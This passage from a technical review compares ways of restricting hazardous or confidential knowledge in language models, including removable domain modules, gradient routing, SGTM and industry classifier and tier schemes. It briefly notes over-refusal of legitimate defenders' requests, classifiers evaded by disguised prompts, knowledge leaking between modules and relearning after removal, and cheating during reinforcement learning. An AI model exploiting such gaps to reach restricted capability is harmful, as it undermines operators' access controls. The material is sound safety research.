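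Researchers also interpret the distinguishability score in opposite ways. Jayaraman and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of strong separation. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Seetha and colleagues (2026) got scores of about 0.61 when they merged adapters according to users' permissions, and they took any score above chance as a sign that the method gives no strong privacy guarantee. A high score means that the adapter has closely memorized its training documents. This may be acceptable if everyone who can use the adapter is also allowed to read the documents, but not if the company wanted to share general lessons from them without revealing the text.

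#### Users with more than one domain

Most employees need several domains at once, and combining adapters turns out to be hard. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three methods for users with two permitted domains. They ran both adapters and averaged the results, merged the two adapters into one, or trained a new adapter on both domains' data. These are the accuracy gaps on the larger model, where a higher number means that the permitted adapters helped more:

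| Dataset | Run both | Merge | Train a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous science and cybersecurity questions | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Short factual questions | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| News stories | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Training a new adapter was best every time, but it requires a separate training run for each combination of domains that users need. Running adapters together failed badly beyond two domains.

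Adapters may interfere with each other because they change the model's parameters in overlapping directions. But Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues found that a merging method designed to account for those directions did no better than simple averaging. They suspect the interference arises later, as the changes interact inside the network. Their evidence is weak because the merged adapters answered only about 0.5% of the factual questions correctly on one model and 1.2% on the other, scores too low to show much difference between the methods.

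### Sixteen profiles from four modules

GRAM's core is always on and each of its four optional modules can be on or off, so there are 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles. Ten modules would give 1,024 profiles, and 20 would give more than a million.

Each profile may need its own test, because every module adds its output to the same internal vector, and later layers process the sum. A module that works well alone could disrupt another. Two modules could also enable a dangerous task that neither supports alone, such as one that requires both virology and specialised code. A company can reduce the testing by offering only a few profiles. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations than the maximum.

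Roland and colleagues tested whether GRAM's modules work together in their 800-million-parameter model. They compared its performance with only the virology module on and with all four on, then did the same with low-rank adapters, adding the adapters' outputs together. GRAM's virology score stayed high in both settings. The adapter model got worse at virology and everything else they measured when all the adapters were on.

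The result is surprising because GRAM never ran more than one optional module at a time during training, and Roland and colleagues say they cannot clearly explain why it combines modules more reliably. The adapters' failure is less surprising, since Jayaraman and colleagues had seen similar interference in different models.

Together with the main experiment, the combination test covers six of the 16 profiles: the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four. The six pairs and four sets of three remain untested. The sets of three matter most for security. The combination test can't show whether a forbidden domain stays inaccessible, because no domain is forbidden when every module is on. A better test would turn on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp together and check whether the model gets better at virology.

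*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls dividing a model's parameters by permission impractical, because restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general ability without harming the model. The paper instead proposes steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs, according to the user's permissions. GRAM's good performance on general text counts against the claim about harm, but the cybersecurity knowledge left in its core supports the claim that clean separation is difficult. Steering doesn't solve that problem either, since the knowledge stays in the weights.

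### How companies restrict access in 2026

AI companies face the same problem with skills such as finding software vulnerabilities, which help both defenders and attackers. The methods they have described control either which requests a capable model answers or which models a customer can access.

Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that classifiers check prompts to Fable 5 for risky subjects. Flagged requests then go to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic kept a similar arrangement for Fable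 5.1, but relaxed it to allow some searches for vulnerabilities in source code.

OpenAI relies more on checking who the customer is. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) announced a limited preview of a cybersecurity model for approved defenders. In August, OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained further on security tasks. Red requires separate approval and stronger verification, and the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. OpenAI's strongest general model, Astra, keeps its standard safeguards in Blue but refuses less often in Red. OpenAI also sets account-security requirements and lets organisations control access by project.

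| Method | What decides | What the restricted user's model still contains |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, as in Fable 5 | The content of the prompt | The full capability, unless the system hands over to a weaker model |
| Account tiers, as in Daybreak Blue | The customer's approval | The full capability, behind stricter safeguards |
| Separate models, as in Daybreak Red | The customer's approval | Whatever the general model learned, without the extra training |
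| Removable modules, as in GRAM | The profile set by the operator | The core and any permitted modules |

Like any rule that depends on the text, a classifier can miss a request that an attacker has disguised well enough, and the request then reaches a model that can fulfil it. If the relevant knowledge were in a module that had been removed, the same disguise would give the attacker only the knowledge in the core. Classifiers also block legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had requests refused. Tiers reduce these refusals for approved customers, but everyone else still depends on the safeguards.

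Of these companies, Anthropic came closest to an internal switch, with a plan it dropped within 48 hours. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, Anthropic had intended to limit, without telling the user, Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, using methods that included rewriting prompts and steering the model's internal activity. After strong public criticism, Anthropic switched to visibly handing those requests to an older model. Steering would have suppressed a capability inside the model, but there would have been no separate module to remove.

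Neither company's documents on these programmes describe removable domain modules. This is only weak evidence that the models lack them, because companies disclose little about how they build their models. *Behold Mythos!*, for example, lists the architecture and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic has said that it hasn't used GRAM in Claude. OpenAI hasn't said whether the extra training in GPT-5.6-Cyber changed a detachable part or the whole model.

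The nearest corporate example concerns confidential data rather than dangerous skills. *Secure LLM inference*, a post on IBM's developer site by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes a framework that chooses adapters according to company policy and the user's role. Roland and colleagues expect that GRAM would require significant engineering work from frontier developers and add complexity that many would rather avoid. Developers can add classifiers and account checks to an existing model, but they must plan GRAM's modules before pretraining starts.

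## What happens when the wrong component is selected?

A selector can mistakenly leave off a module that would have helped or switch on one the user has no right to use.

Deleting a module from the copy of the model that a user can reach prevents the second mistake for that module, because the selector can't run parameters that aren't there. The first mistake is still possible, since the selector can choose badly among the remaining modules, and every legitimate request for the deleted domain now goes to something less suitable.

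A company that keeps every module on its server and relies on one selector has to balance leaks against failures to run a module that someone needs. Setting the selector to run a hospital's personnel module less often reduces leaks, but it also leaves the module off for more of the managers who need it. A separate rule that checks permission first avoids this trade-off. The selector can then make mistakes only about relevance, though these can still be serious.

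### What a bad choice costs

Shi and colleagues measured the harm from selecting the wrong component while testing alternatives to FlexOlmo. They started with a public model and three copies of it, one trained further on mathematics, one on code and one on educational text. A chat model sorted every test question into mathematics, code, general science and academic content, or "other", and only the matching model answered it. They tried both OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 as the classifier, with the same instructions.

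| Who answers | Mathematics | Code | MMLU exams | Average of eight test groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics specialist | 50.4 | 18.1 | 51.1 | 42.5 |
| Code specialist | 6.0 | 22.4 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Educational text specialist | 13.1 | 4.3 | 57.7 | 37.2 |
| Model chosen by OLMo | 41.5 | 20.7 | 50.0 | 40.8 |
| Model chosen by Llama | 21.5 | 17.3 | 57.7 | 40.0 |

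The specialists were the same in the last two rows, so the 20-point gap in mathematics comes from the classifiers. If the misclassified mathematics questions all went to the public model and were no harder than the others, the scores would mean that OLMo sent about 79% of the mathematics questions to the mathematics specialist and Llama only 32%.

However, Llama was the better classifier on MMLU. OLMo scored lower there than the public model and two of the specialists, which suggests that it sent some exam questions to the code specialist.

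On average, both classifiers did worse than sending every question to the mathematics specialist. Choosing the best model for each of the eight test groups would have given an average of 46.4, close to the 46.7 that FlexOlmo scored without its optional router training. The specialists were therefore good enough to compete with FlexOlmo, but poor selection greatly reduced their combined score. Shi and colleagues' comparison used only 100 questions per task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

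A badly chosen specialist can also be worse than no specialist. The code specialist scored 27 points below the public model on MMLU, because its extra training had damaged its general knowledge. In a larger test with seven specialists, the creative writing specialist scored 1.7 in mathematics, compared with 8.2 for the public model.

This damage depends on how developers train the specialists. It is much smaller in BAR's experts, which also train on general instructions. *Train Separately, Merge Together* reports that the starting model scored 23.6 in mathematics, while the experts for code, tool use and safety scored between 21.8 and 26.9. Choosing one of these experts for a mathematics question loses the benefit of the mathematics expert, which scored 55.8, but does little further harm. When the tool-use expert's instruction data covered only tool use, it scored just 12.3 in mathematics.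 Developers can therefore reduce the harm from selection errors before they build a selector.

### Estimating the domain with Bayes' rule

DEMix has a way to avoid committing to one expert. Gururangan and colleagues treat the domain as unknown and weight each expert by the probability that the text belongs to its domain. The prediction for the next token is

p(next token) = Σⱼ p(next token | text, domain j) × p(domain j | text)

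The first factor is what the model predicts with expert j running. Bayes' rule gives the second:

p(domain j | text) = p(text | domain j) × p(domain j) / Σᵢ p(text | domain i) × p(domain i)

Here p(text | domain j) is the probability that the model assigns to the text so far when expert j runs. An expert that predicted the text well gains weight. The prior, p(domain j), is expert j's weight before the model reads the text. The method adds no parameters and needs no training.

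In this example with invented numbers, a model has only a medical expert and a news expert, with equal priors, and the text so far is "warfarin thins". The medical expert gives these words a probability of 0.004 and the news expert 0.001, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the medical expert then gives "blood" a probability of 0.30 and the news expert 0.10, the blended probability is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. Once "blood" appears, the medical expert's weight rises to 0.24/0.26, or about 0.92, and the news expert's falls to about 0.08.

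The prior matters most when the text is short. If the news expert had started with a prior of 0.8, the two experts would have had equal weights after "warfarin thins". Gururangan and colleagues tried three priors:

- The uniform prior gives every domain the same starting weight.
- The updating prior is a moving average of the weights from earlier blocks of 1,024 tokens. Each step back in time multiplies a block's influence by λ. A λ of 0.3 usually worked well, which gives the latest block about 70% of the influence.
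- The cached prior comes from running the model on 100 blocks of similar text beforehand, and then stays fixed.

They tested these on eight kinds of text that the model had not trained on, including tweets, contracts and restaurant reviews. The table gives average perplexity (lower is better) for the smallest and largest models.

| Method | 125 million parameters per token | 1.3 billion parameters per token |
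|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Plain average of all eight experts | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| Bayes' rule, uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Bayes' rule, updating prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Bayes' rule, cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Dense model, balanced training | 25.3 | 17.1 |

The researchers ran all eight experts on each test set and reported the best result in the first row, so no selector that picks one expert per dataset could beat it. At the larger size, that result was still 4 points worse than the dense model's. Blending the experts closed that gap but gave almost no lead over the dense model, whereas at the smaller size blending clearly beat it.

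The weights also show that a person choosing experts by their labels might choose badly. Gururangan and colleagues found that the web-page expert got most of the weight on contracts, although the model had an expert trained on court opinions. On Reddit comments, the Reddit expert got about 80% of the weight, the web-page expert 11% and the news expert 8%. Blending the experts lowered perplexity on Reddit to 28.1, from 30.6 with the Reddit expert alone, and was slightly better than the dense model's 28.4. Running only the expert with the correct label was therefore not the best choice.

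These gains may not carry over to a single question. The cached prior uses 102,400 tokens of similar text, and the estimates usually took about 50 blocks, or 51,000 tokens, to settle. The warfarin question has about a dozen tokens. The closest tested case to this is the uniform prior, which did worse than the balanced dense model at the larger size. A clinic's assistant could build a good prior from past requests, but a general chatbot has less text to build one from when a new user arrives.

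### Predicting a question is different from answering it

Bayes' rule favours the expert that best predicts the text, which may not be the one that will give the user the best answer. Shi and colleagues also tested Branch-Train-Merge, an earlier method that blends the predictions of separate models, giving more weight to those that predict the test question well. This weighting is essentially DEMix's rule with a uniform prior.

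On code, the blend scored 22.3, almost the same as the code specialist. On mathematics, it scored 21.2, less than half the mathematics specialist's 50.4. This is probably because a school mathematics problem about shopping reads like ordinary prose. The public model can predict its wording about as well as the mathematics specialist can, so it gets a large weight even though it can't solve the problem. Code looks less like other text, so a model that predicts it well is more likely to be able to write it. FlexOlmo's router, which chooses experts separately in each layer, scored 51.5 on mathematics.

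DEMix's own tests couldn't reveal this problem, because they measured how well the blend predicted text, which is also what its weights reward.

The weights can also hide that no expert is suitable, because they always add up to one. If one expert gives a text a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and another gives it 10⁻⁶³, the first gets 99.9% of the weight, even if both predicted the text badly. A developer could catch this by checking whether the leading expert predicts the text about as well as it usually predicts text from its own domain.

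*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) covers two failures: choosing the wrong expert and having no suitable expert. Mars argues that both lead to confident, coherent answers that are wrong, because an expert applies familiar patterns to a problem that only looks familiar. Mars proposes running several experts and treating disagreement as a warning. The paper is purely theoretical. The warning would fail whenever the experts make the same mistake, which seems likely if they share attention layers and most of their training.

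### Choosing a subset in EMO

EMO's operator chooses a subset of experts before the model receives any questions, usually based on the router's average weights on a few examples. Wang and colleagues compared this method with Easy-EP, a slower and more elaborate way of pruning mixture-of-experts models, and with picking experts at random.

EMO scored about the same whether its experts were selected by the router's averages or by Easy-EP, even with small subsets. Easy-EP helped the standard MoE when many experts remained, but the model's smaller subsets still did poorly. When experts were selected at random, scores quickly fell toward chance. The choice of experts therefore matters a great deal, but the router's averages are good enough for selecting them in EMO.

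A single example prompt was enough to choose a subset, although each prompt included five solved questions for the MMLU exams and eight for school mathematics. When the prompts contained only questions, without solved examples, five prompts still worked nearly as well as the full set. On school mathematics, EMO scored better when the operator used fewer examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging over many examples may make it harder to identify which experts matter.

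A few sample answers show what happens when a subset is too small. The question was how much Tom pays in a year for four car washes a month at $15 each. With eight experts per layer, EMO multiplied 4 by 15 and answered $60, the cost for one month. The standard MoE with eight experts produced a meaningless string of numbers. A hurried reader might accept the $60 but not the string of numbers, so a model that works well with missing parts may make its selection errors harder to notice.

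None of these tests measured how a subset chosen for medicine would perform on law. The removal test for NULLs provides some evidence about selecting a similar but wrong source, because Ghosal and colleagues ran the most similar article's sinks in place of the correct article's. The results suggest that this mistake could leave the model fluent and generally well informed but without the fact the user needs.

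### Why routers don't learn from wrong choices

Training a router on ordinary text doesn't necessarily teach it to choose well. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in four standard MoEs, using correct solutions the models had written, mostly to mathematics problems. At each token, they tried 32 other sets of experts in place of the router's set in one layer, all of the same size, and checked which set gave the highest probability to the actual next token.

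Most tokens were easy to predict with almost any set of experts. But for the hardest 7% of tokens in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router chose the best of the 33 sets tested only 0.8% of the time. The router's choice gave the right token an average probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best set.

The router's choice was among the top ten of the 33 sets 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 30.3% expected from a random ranking. The researchers created the alternatives by adding noise to the router's scores, which may explain why the original choice tended to fall in the middle. The best of the 33 sets is also a demanding standard, since nobody can identify it until the right token is known. Still, the model contained better combinations that its router had no good way to select.

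Yoon and colleagues trace this to training. The prediction loss depends only on the experts that ran, so it gives the router no information about whether a different set would have done better. Load balancing doesn't help, because it depends only on how often each expert runs. They retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the parameters, on comparisons between sets of experts. This changed how often two of the models solved competition problems.

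A domain selector can also keep choosing a worse module without anyone noticing. If a hospital's system always sends drug questions to one module, its logs won't show whether another module would have answered some of them better. The hospital could find out by running several permitted modules on a sample of requests and comparing the answers.

### The price of blending

Blending protects against leaving out the right expert, but it uses more computation and weakens the case for separate modules. DEMix must run the text through all eight experts to calculate their weights with Bayes' rule, so a log of what ran would list every expert for every request.

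Systems that run fewer experts face a similar problem. FlexOlmo's MMLU scores improved until four of its eight experts ran on each token. A later version with only three experts ran all of them every time. It outscored a dense model trained with the same compute, 52.8 to 49.8, but used 2.5 times as much computation to answer. BAR needs four of its five experts:

| Experts active in BAR | Mathematics | Code | Overall |
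|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 31.1 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 49.1 |

With two of its five experts active, BAR scored only 23.4 in mathematics. A version with just the original model's expert and the mathematics expert scored 57.9, so two experts can be enough. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the router, perhaps because it learned to set its weights with more experts running. An auditor learns almost nothing from knowing that four of BAR's five experts were active.

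A log of the weights would be more informative than a list of active experts. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) reports that blends of adapters often put most of their weight on just one, so a blend may have an obvious main contributor. However, a small weight doesn't prove that an expert had a small effect. The paper's method runs exactly one adapter per token and preserves each adapter's behaviour with far fewer trainable parameters than blending methods.

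Small weights matter more when a module is restricted. Suppose the personnel module has a weight of 4% and gives a 50% probability to a word that reveals why a colleague was suspended, while the other modules give that word zero probability. The blended probability is 2%, so the word would appear in about 2 of every 100 answers. People can also manipulate selectors, which is another reason to enforce permissions outside them.

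Removing forbidden modules before calculating the weights prevents such leaks. But the remaining weights add up to one, which can make a poor match look certain. If only the billing module is left, it gets 100% of the weight even on a question about a suspension. The system therefore still needs a rule for when no permitted module is good enough.

### What to do when the domain is uncertain

An uncertain system has several options besides trusting its best guess:

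| Rule | When it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the shared or public parts | General knowledge is enough | Loses skills that only a specialist has |
| Blend the permitted modules | The text resembles several domains | Costs more and makes the record less useful |
| Refuse | A wrong answer could do serious harm | Turns away legitimate requests |
| Ask the user | A short reply would settle the subject | Adds a delay, and the reply can't establish permission |

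A model can fall back only if it works without its specialists. FlexOlmo can fall back on its public expert, and GRAM's core also works alone. DEMix has no general feedforward layer, so at least one domain expert always has to run.

How confident a system should be before choosing a specialist depends on what a mistake would cost. The scores from Shi and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Suppose the selector believes with probability p that it has found the right specialist, and otherwise the question goes to the code specialist by mistake. For mathematics, the specialist is worth using instead of the public model if

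50.4p + 6.0(1 − p) > 8.1

which holds whenever p is above about 5%. For MMLU, where the educational text specialist is the right choice, the condition is

57.7p + 30.0(1 − p) > 57.0

and p has to be above 97%. So a single confidence threshold for all domains would be a mistake. Gambling on a specialist makes sense for mathematics, where the public model is nearly useless, but not for general exam questions, which it already answers almost as well as the best specialist.

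A system can sometimes recover from a wrong selection by checking its answer and trying again. *LangSelect* (2026) studies a related choice, which programming language a model should use for a task. With a simple rule based on the task's domain, and another attempt whenever the first program failed, 92.9% of tasks passed, compared with 92.7% when the first language was chosen with perfect hindsight. Only 12.4% of tasks needed another attempt. Retrying works here because a computer can test a program in seconds. Advice about ibuprofen can't be tested that way, so a medical assistant would more often have to ask the user or decline to answer.

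Asking the user to clarify is probably the best rule for many ambiguous requests. "What is the maximum dose?" could concern a patient, a pet or a radiation badge, and one reply would settle which. But the system should use that reply only to choose among the permitted modules, because a user can lie.

### Requests that span domains or change subject

Some requests need two modules even when they are unambiguous. Calculating a child's drug dose from body weight requires both medical knowledge and arithmetic. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) gives the combination of mathematics and medicine as a reason to blend adapters according to the input.

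*MoLoRA* (2026) instead chooses adapters separately for each token, so one answer can use a medical adapter for a drug's name and a mathematical one for a calculation. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and four such adapters beat an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family on four reasoning benchmarks. Its learned router matched the results of assigning the best adapter to each domain by hand. However, each benchmark tests one kind of reasoning, so the results don't show how well the router would choose adapters for a request that mixes several kinds.

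Choosing modules token by token makes the record longer and harder to read. Keeping every module the request needs on throughout makes the record simpler but exposes more of the model. This hardly matters in the dosing example, but it matters more if a request combines a harmless subject with a restricted one. If the nurse asks about ibuprofen and a colleague's suspension in the same message, the assistant should answer the first part with the permitted modules and say plainly that it can't help with the second.

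Conversations also change subject. The nurse might discuss warfarin for ten minutes, then ask for a spreadsheet formula to track doses. A system that chose its modules only at the start would answer the second request with the wrong ones. If it chooses again for each message, it has to use earlier messages as well, since a follow-up such as "and if she's over 80?" contains no medical words.

DEMix's updating prior is one compromise. After one block on a new subject, about 70% of the prior comes from that block. But a block is 1,024 tokens, far longer than most messages, so an assistant would probably have to update the prior more often, with noisier estimates.

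EMO's router may select experts for a subject very early in a document. Wang and colleagues found that the first token goes to its own group of experts, and that from the second token onwards the routing usually follows a pattern that often stays stable to the end. They observed this in training documents, most of which keep to one subject, so the stability may reflect the documents more than a tendency of the router to keep using the same experts. Testing it on conversations that change subject halfway would show whether it switches experts when the subject changes.

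Changing modules partway through a conversation also creates a problem for control. Suppose an operator switches off the patient-records module. Anything it helped to write is still in the text, and the attention layers can still use vectors that the model computed while the module was on. To withdraw access fully, the system has to remove the restricted text and recompute the rest with the module off, or start a new conversation.

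## What if training labels are missing, wrong or overlapping?

Even a selector that makes no mistakes at run time can leave restricted knowledge in use, because the training labels determined which parameters learned from which text. For example, if a paper on how a virus enters cells is labelled as general text, the shared parts of the model learn from it, and switching off the virology module later leaves that knowledge in place.

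Unlabeled text can make up a large share of a domain. If half of the 40 million virology tokens in GRAM's main experiment had no label and the developers treated them as general text, as data filtering does, about 20 million virology tokens would train the core.

### How good are the labels?

Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers label them with automatic filters that need little compute. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to go on to the second stage. Second, a small classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain unwanted material.

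*Beyond Data Filtering* reports that this classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents (its recall) and that 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision). In a collection with 10,000 hazardous documents, it would catch 9,800 and miss 200, but also flag about 12,500 harmless ones.

Developers can choose whether they would rather miss restricted documents or flag harmless ones. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately filtered too much. For the main stage of pretraining, it skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, 8.42% of the documents. In a model with removable modules, the core learns restricted material from any document the labels miss. When a harmless document is flagged by mistake, the module learns from it, and every user without access to that module may lose what it learned.

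### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the training method behind both GRAM and SGTM. Depending on the text, gradient routing blocks the gradients, and therefore the updates, of some parameters. For a layer with output a, the basic version computes

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The output is therefore a whether the mask m is 1 or 0. With m = 1 the layer learns as usual, and with m = 0 that output contributes to the prediction without passing back any learning signal.

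Cloud and colleagues tested how the method handles missing labels, using a model with 28 million parameters. The model was meant to forget all children's stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up about 20% of the data. They added neurons to the model and directed the learning from selected words in the labelled stories to those neurons. They treated unlabelled forest stories as ordinary stories. After training, they deleted the added neurons.

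With complete labels, data filtering resisted retraining best. When any labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forest stories. It also did more damage to predictions on other stories. A DEMix-style model with one expert for forest stories and one for everything else failed unless every story had a label. Its general expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and a much larger set of other stories, so deleting the forest expert improved predictions on forest stories.

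#### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues explain the difference by absorption, the tendency of unlabelled text to be learned mainly in the module already specialised for its domain. They propose three steps:

1. Labelled forest stories create features in the extra neurons that are useful for forest stories in general.
2. Those neurons also run on unlabelled forest stories and improve the predictions.
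3. The remaining error is smaller, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

The second step can't happen in DEMix, because the forest expert is off whenever a story lacks the forest label.

Absorption can also extend to related subjects. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers confined learning from the word "California" to one entry of the model's internal vector. After training, that entry also aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although learning from those words had not been confined.

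### Selective gradient masking

Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced in December 2025, is a stricter version of gradient routing. Developers reserve part of every transformer block for the domain they want to remove. The reserved part contains some of the feedforward neurons and some of the attention heads, the units that draw in information from earlier tokens. The training text then falls into three groups:

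| Text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the restricted domain | Everything | Only the reserved part |
| Confidently labelled as general | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Everything | Everything |

The second rule trains the model to work without the reserved part. The third makes absorption possible. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

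The 2024 method blocked gradients at a layer's output. This disturbed learning in earlier layers and still let restricted text change some parameters it was not meant to affect. SGTM computes all gradients normally, then discards those for parameters that should not change.

#### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The first test tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. In each block, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feedforward neurons for Spanish. They then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group and compared SGTM with a filter that removed only the labelled Spanish stories.

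The filtered model learned a lot of Spanish as soon as a few Spanish stories got past the filter, while SGTM's Spanish improved much more slowly. SGTM was somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training. But when the researchers compared the two models at equal levels of English, SGTM was still worse at Spanish.

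To measure how much Spanish reached the rest of the model, they trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. They then calculated

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match SGTM) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training)

With 20% of the Spanish data unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage, the second number divided by the first, was about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

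In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Larger models always leaked less across the range tested, from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, larger models also train on more text, so total leakage could grow even as the rate falls. Spanish is also an easy case, because languages are easier to separate than academic subjects.

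#### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test is closer to the problem developers face. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They labeled each article using Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which marked 3.7% of the tokens as biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

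The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. The penalty should be high for biology text and low for everything else. A negative penalty means the model predicted the text better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
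| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they trained on other articles in place of the biology ones. SGTM's compute penalty on general knowledge was small, at 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). These percentages can't be converted into GRAM's compute ratios, because they come from a fit to the final losses of four models of different sizes, while GRAM's ratios come from the course of a single model's training.

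SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter did, even though it trained on the medical and chemistry articles that the filter excluded. Those articles contain some biology, much of which apparently ended up in the reserved part. The pattern was similar when the researchers repeated the experiment with military topics instead of biology.

To test whether the knowledge would return, they fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model:

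| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Post-hoc unlearning | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM resisted relearning biology partly because it started as a slightly weaker model. When the filtered models were stopped early to match its general knowledge, SGTM recovered biology about as fast as the model trained with the weak filter. It also improved faster than that model at first, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

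These settings are less attractive for a developer who wants to offer biology to approved users, because the model performed poorly on biology even with the reserved part on, with an 85% compute penalty. Looser masking and a larger reserved part reduced this penalty to 30%, and removing the part still raised it to 88%. The developer has to choose between making the reserved part more useful and removing biology as cleanly as possible.

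### GRAM with half its labels

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with half of its training data unlabelled, on the same four domains with a 400-million-parameter model. At this size each domain has about 20 million tokens, so about 10 million in each had no label. For filtering and low-rank adapters, they treated unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they ran and updated the core and all four modules on unlabelled text.

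With all the modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed domains, meaning that the baseline matched it after 60% of its training. Filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. Filtering had scored 0.53 with complete labels in the 800-million-parameter experiment, so losing half the labels undid most of its effect but weakened GRAM much less. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering (0.96 against 0.99).

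The test covered only the profile with every module off, so it doesn't show how well a virology module trained on half-labelled data works. It also doesn't rule out leaks between modules. All four modules ran and learned on unlabelled virology papers, so the cybersecurity module may have learned some virology. An operator who switched on only the cybersecurity module might then restore some of the forbidden virology knowledge.

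### Is absorption the cause?

Roland and colleagues suggest that absorption explains GRAM's advantage but list this among their open questions. The most direct evidence for absorption comes from the bilingual SGTM model. Researchers gave it new stories without any masking and measured how strongly each story would change each part of the network, relative to the size of that part's parameters. Spanish stories would have mainly changed the reserved part, and English stories the rest.

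However, the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages. If only size mattered, it should have learned more from unlabelled Spanish than the leakage tests found. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too. They measured the updates in a model trained with perfect labels, so the experiment doesn't show that absorption occurs when labels are missing.

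Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern when they used gradient routing to stop models cheating during reinforcement learning. In exploratory experiments on toy tasks, the updates did not separate strongly between the two parts. They describe another possible mechanism, called inoculation, in which a module that already predicts an unlabelled text well leaves little error for any part of the model to learn from.

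Absorption and inoculation are hard to tell apart because both can reduce the change to the core by the same amount. To use invented numbers, suppose an unlabelled virology paper would normally change the core by 10 units. Under absorption, the total change is still 10, but the module changes by 8 and the core by 2. Under inoculation, the total falls to 4, and the module and the core change by 2 each.

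Ward and colleagues have some evidence that inoculation isn't the whole explanation. In one experiment, they trained an adapter on examples of cheating, froze it, then trained a second adapter on the remaining data. This worked less well than training both together with gradient routing. The experiment used one training run per method. It also concerned behaviour, so the result may not carry over to knowledge of a domain.

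### Labels that are missing for a reason

In the bilingual test and the GRAM test, researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled documents were representative of the unlabelled ones. Real filters make systematic mistakes. For example, a filter that searches for English technical terms will tend to miss discussions in slang or another language. Absorption would probably help least with such documents, because a module trained on standard papers may not improve predictions on very different text.

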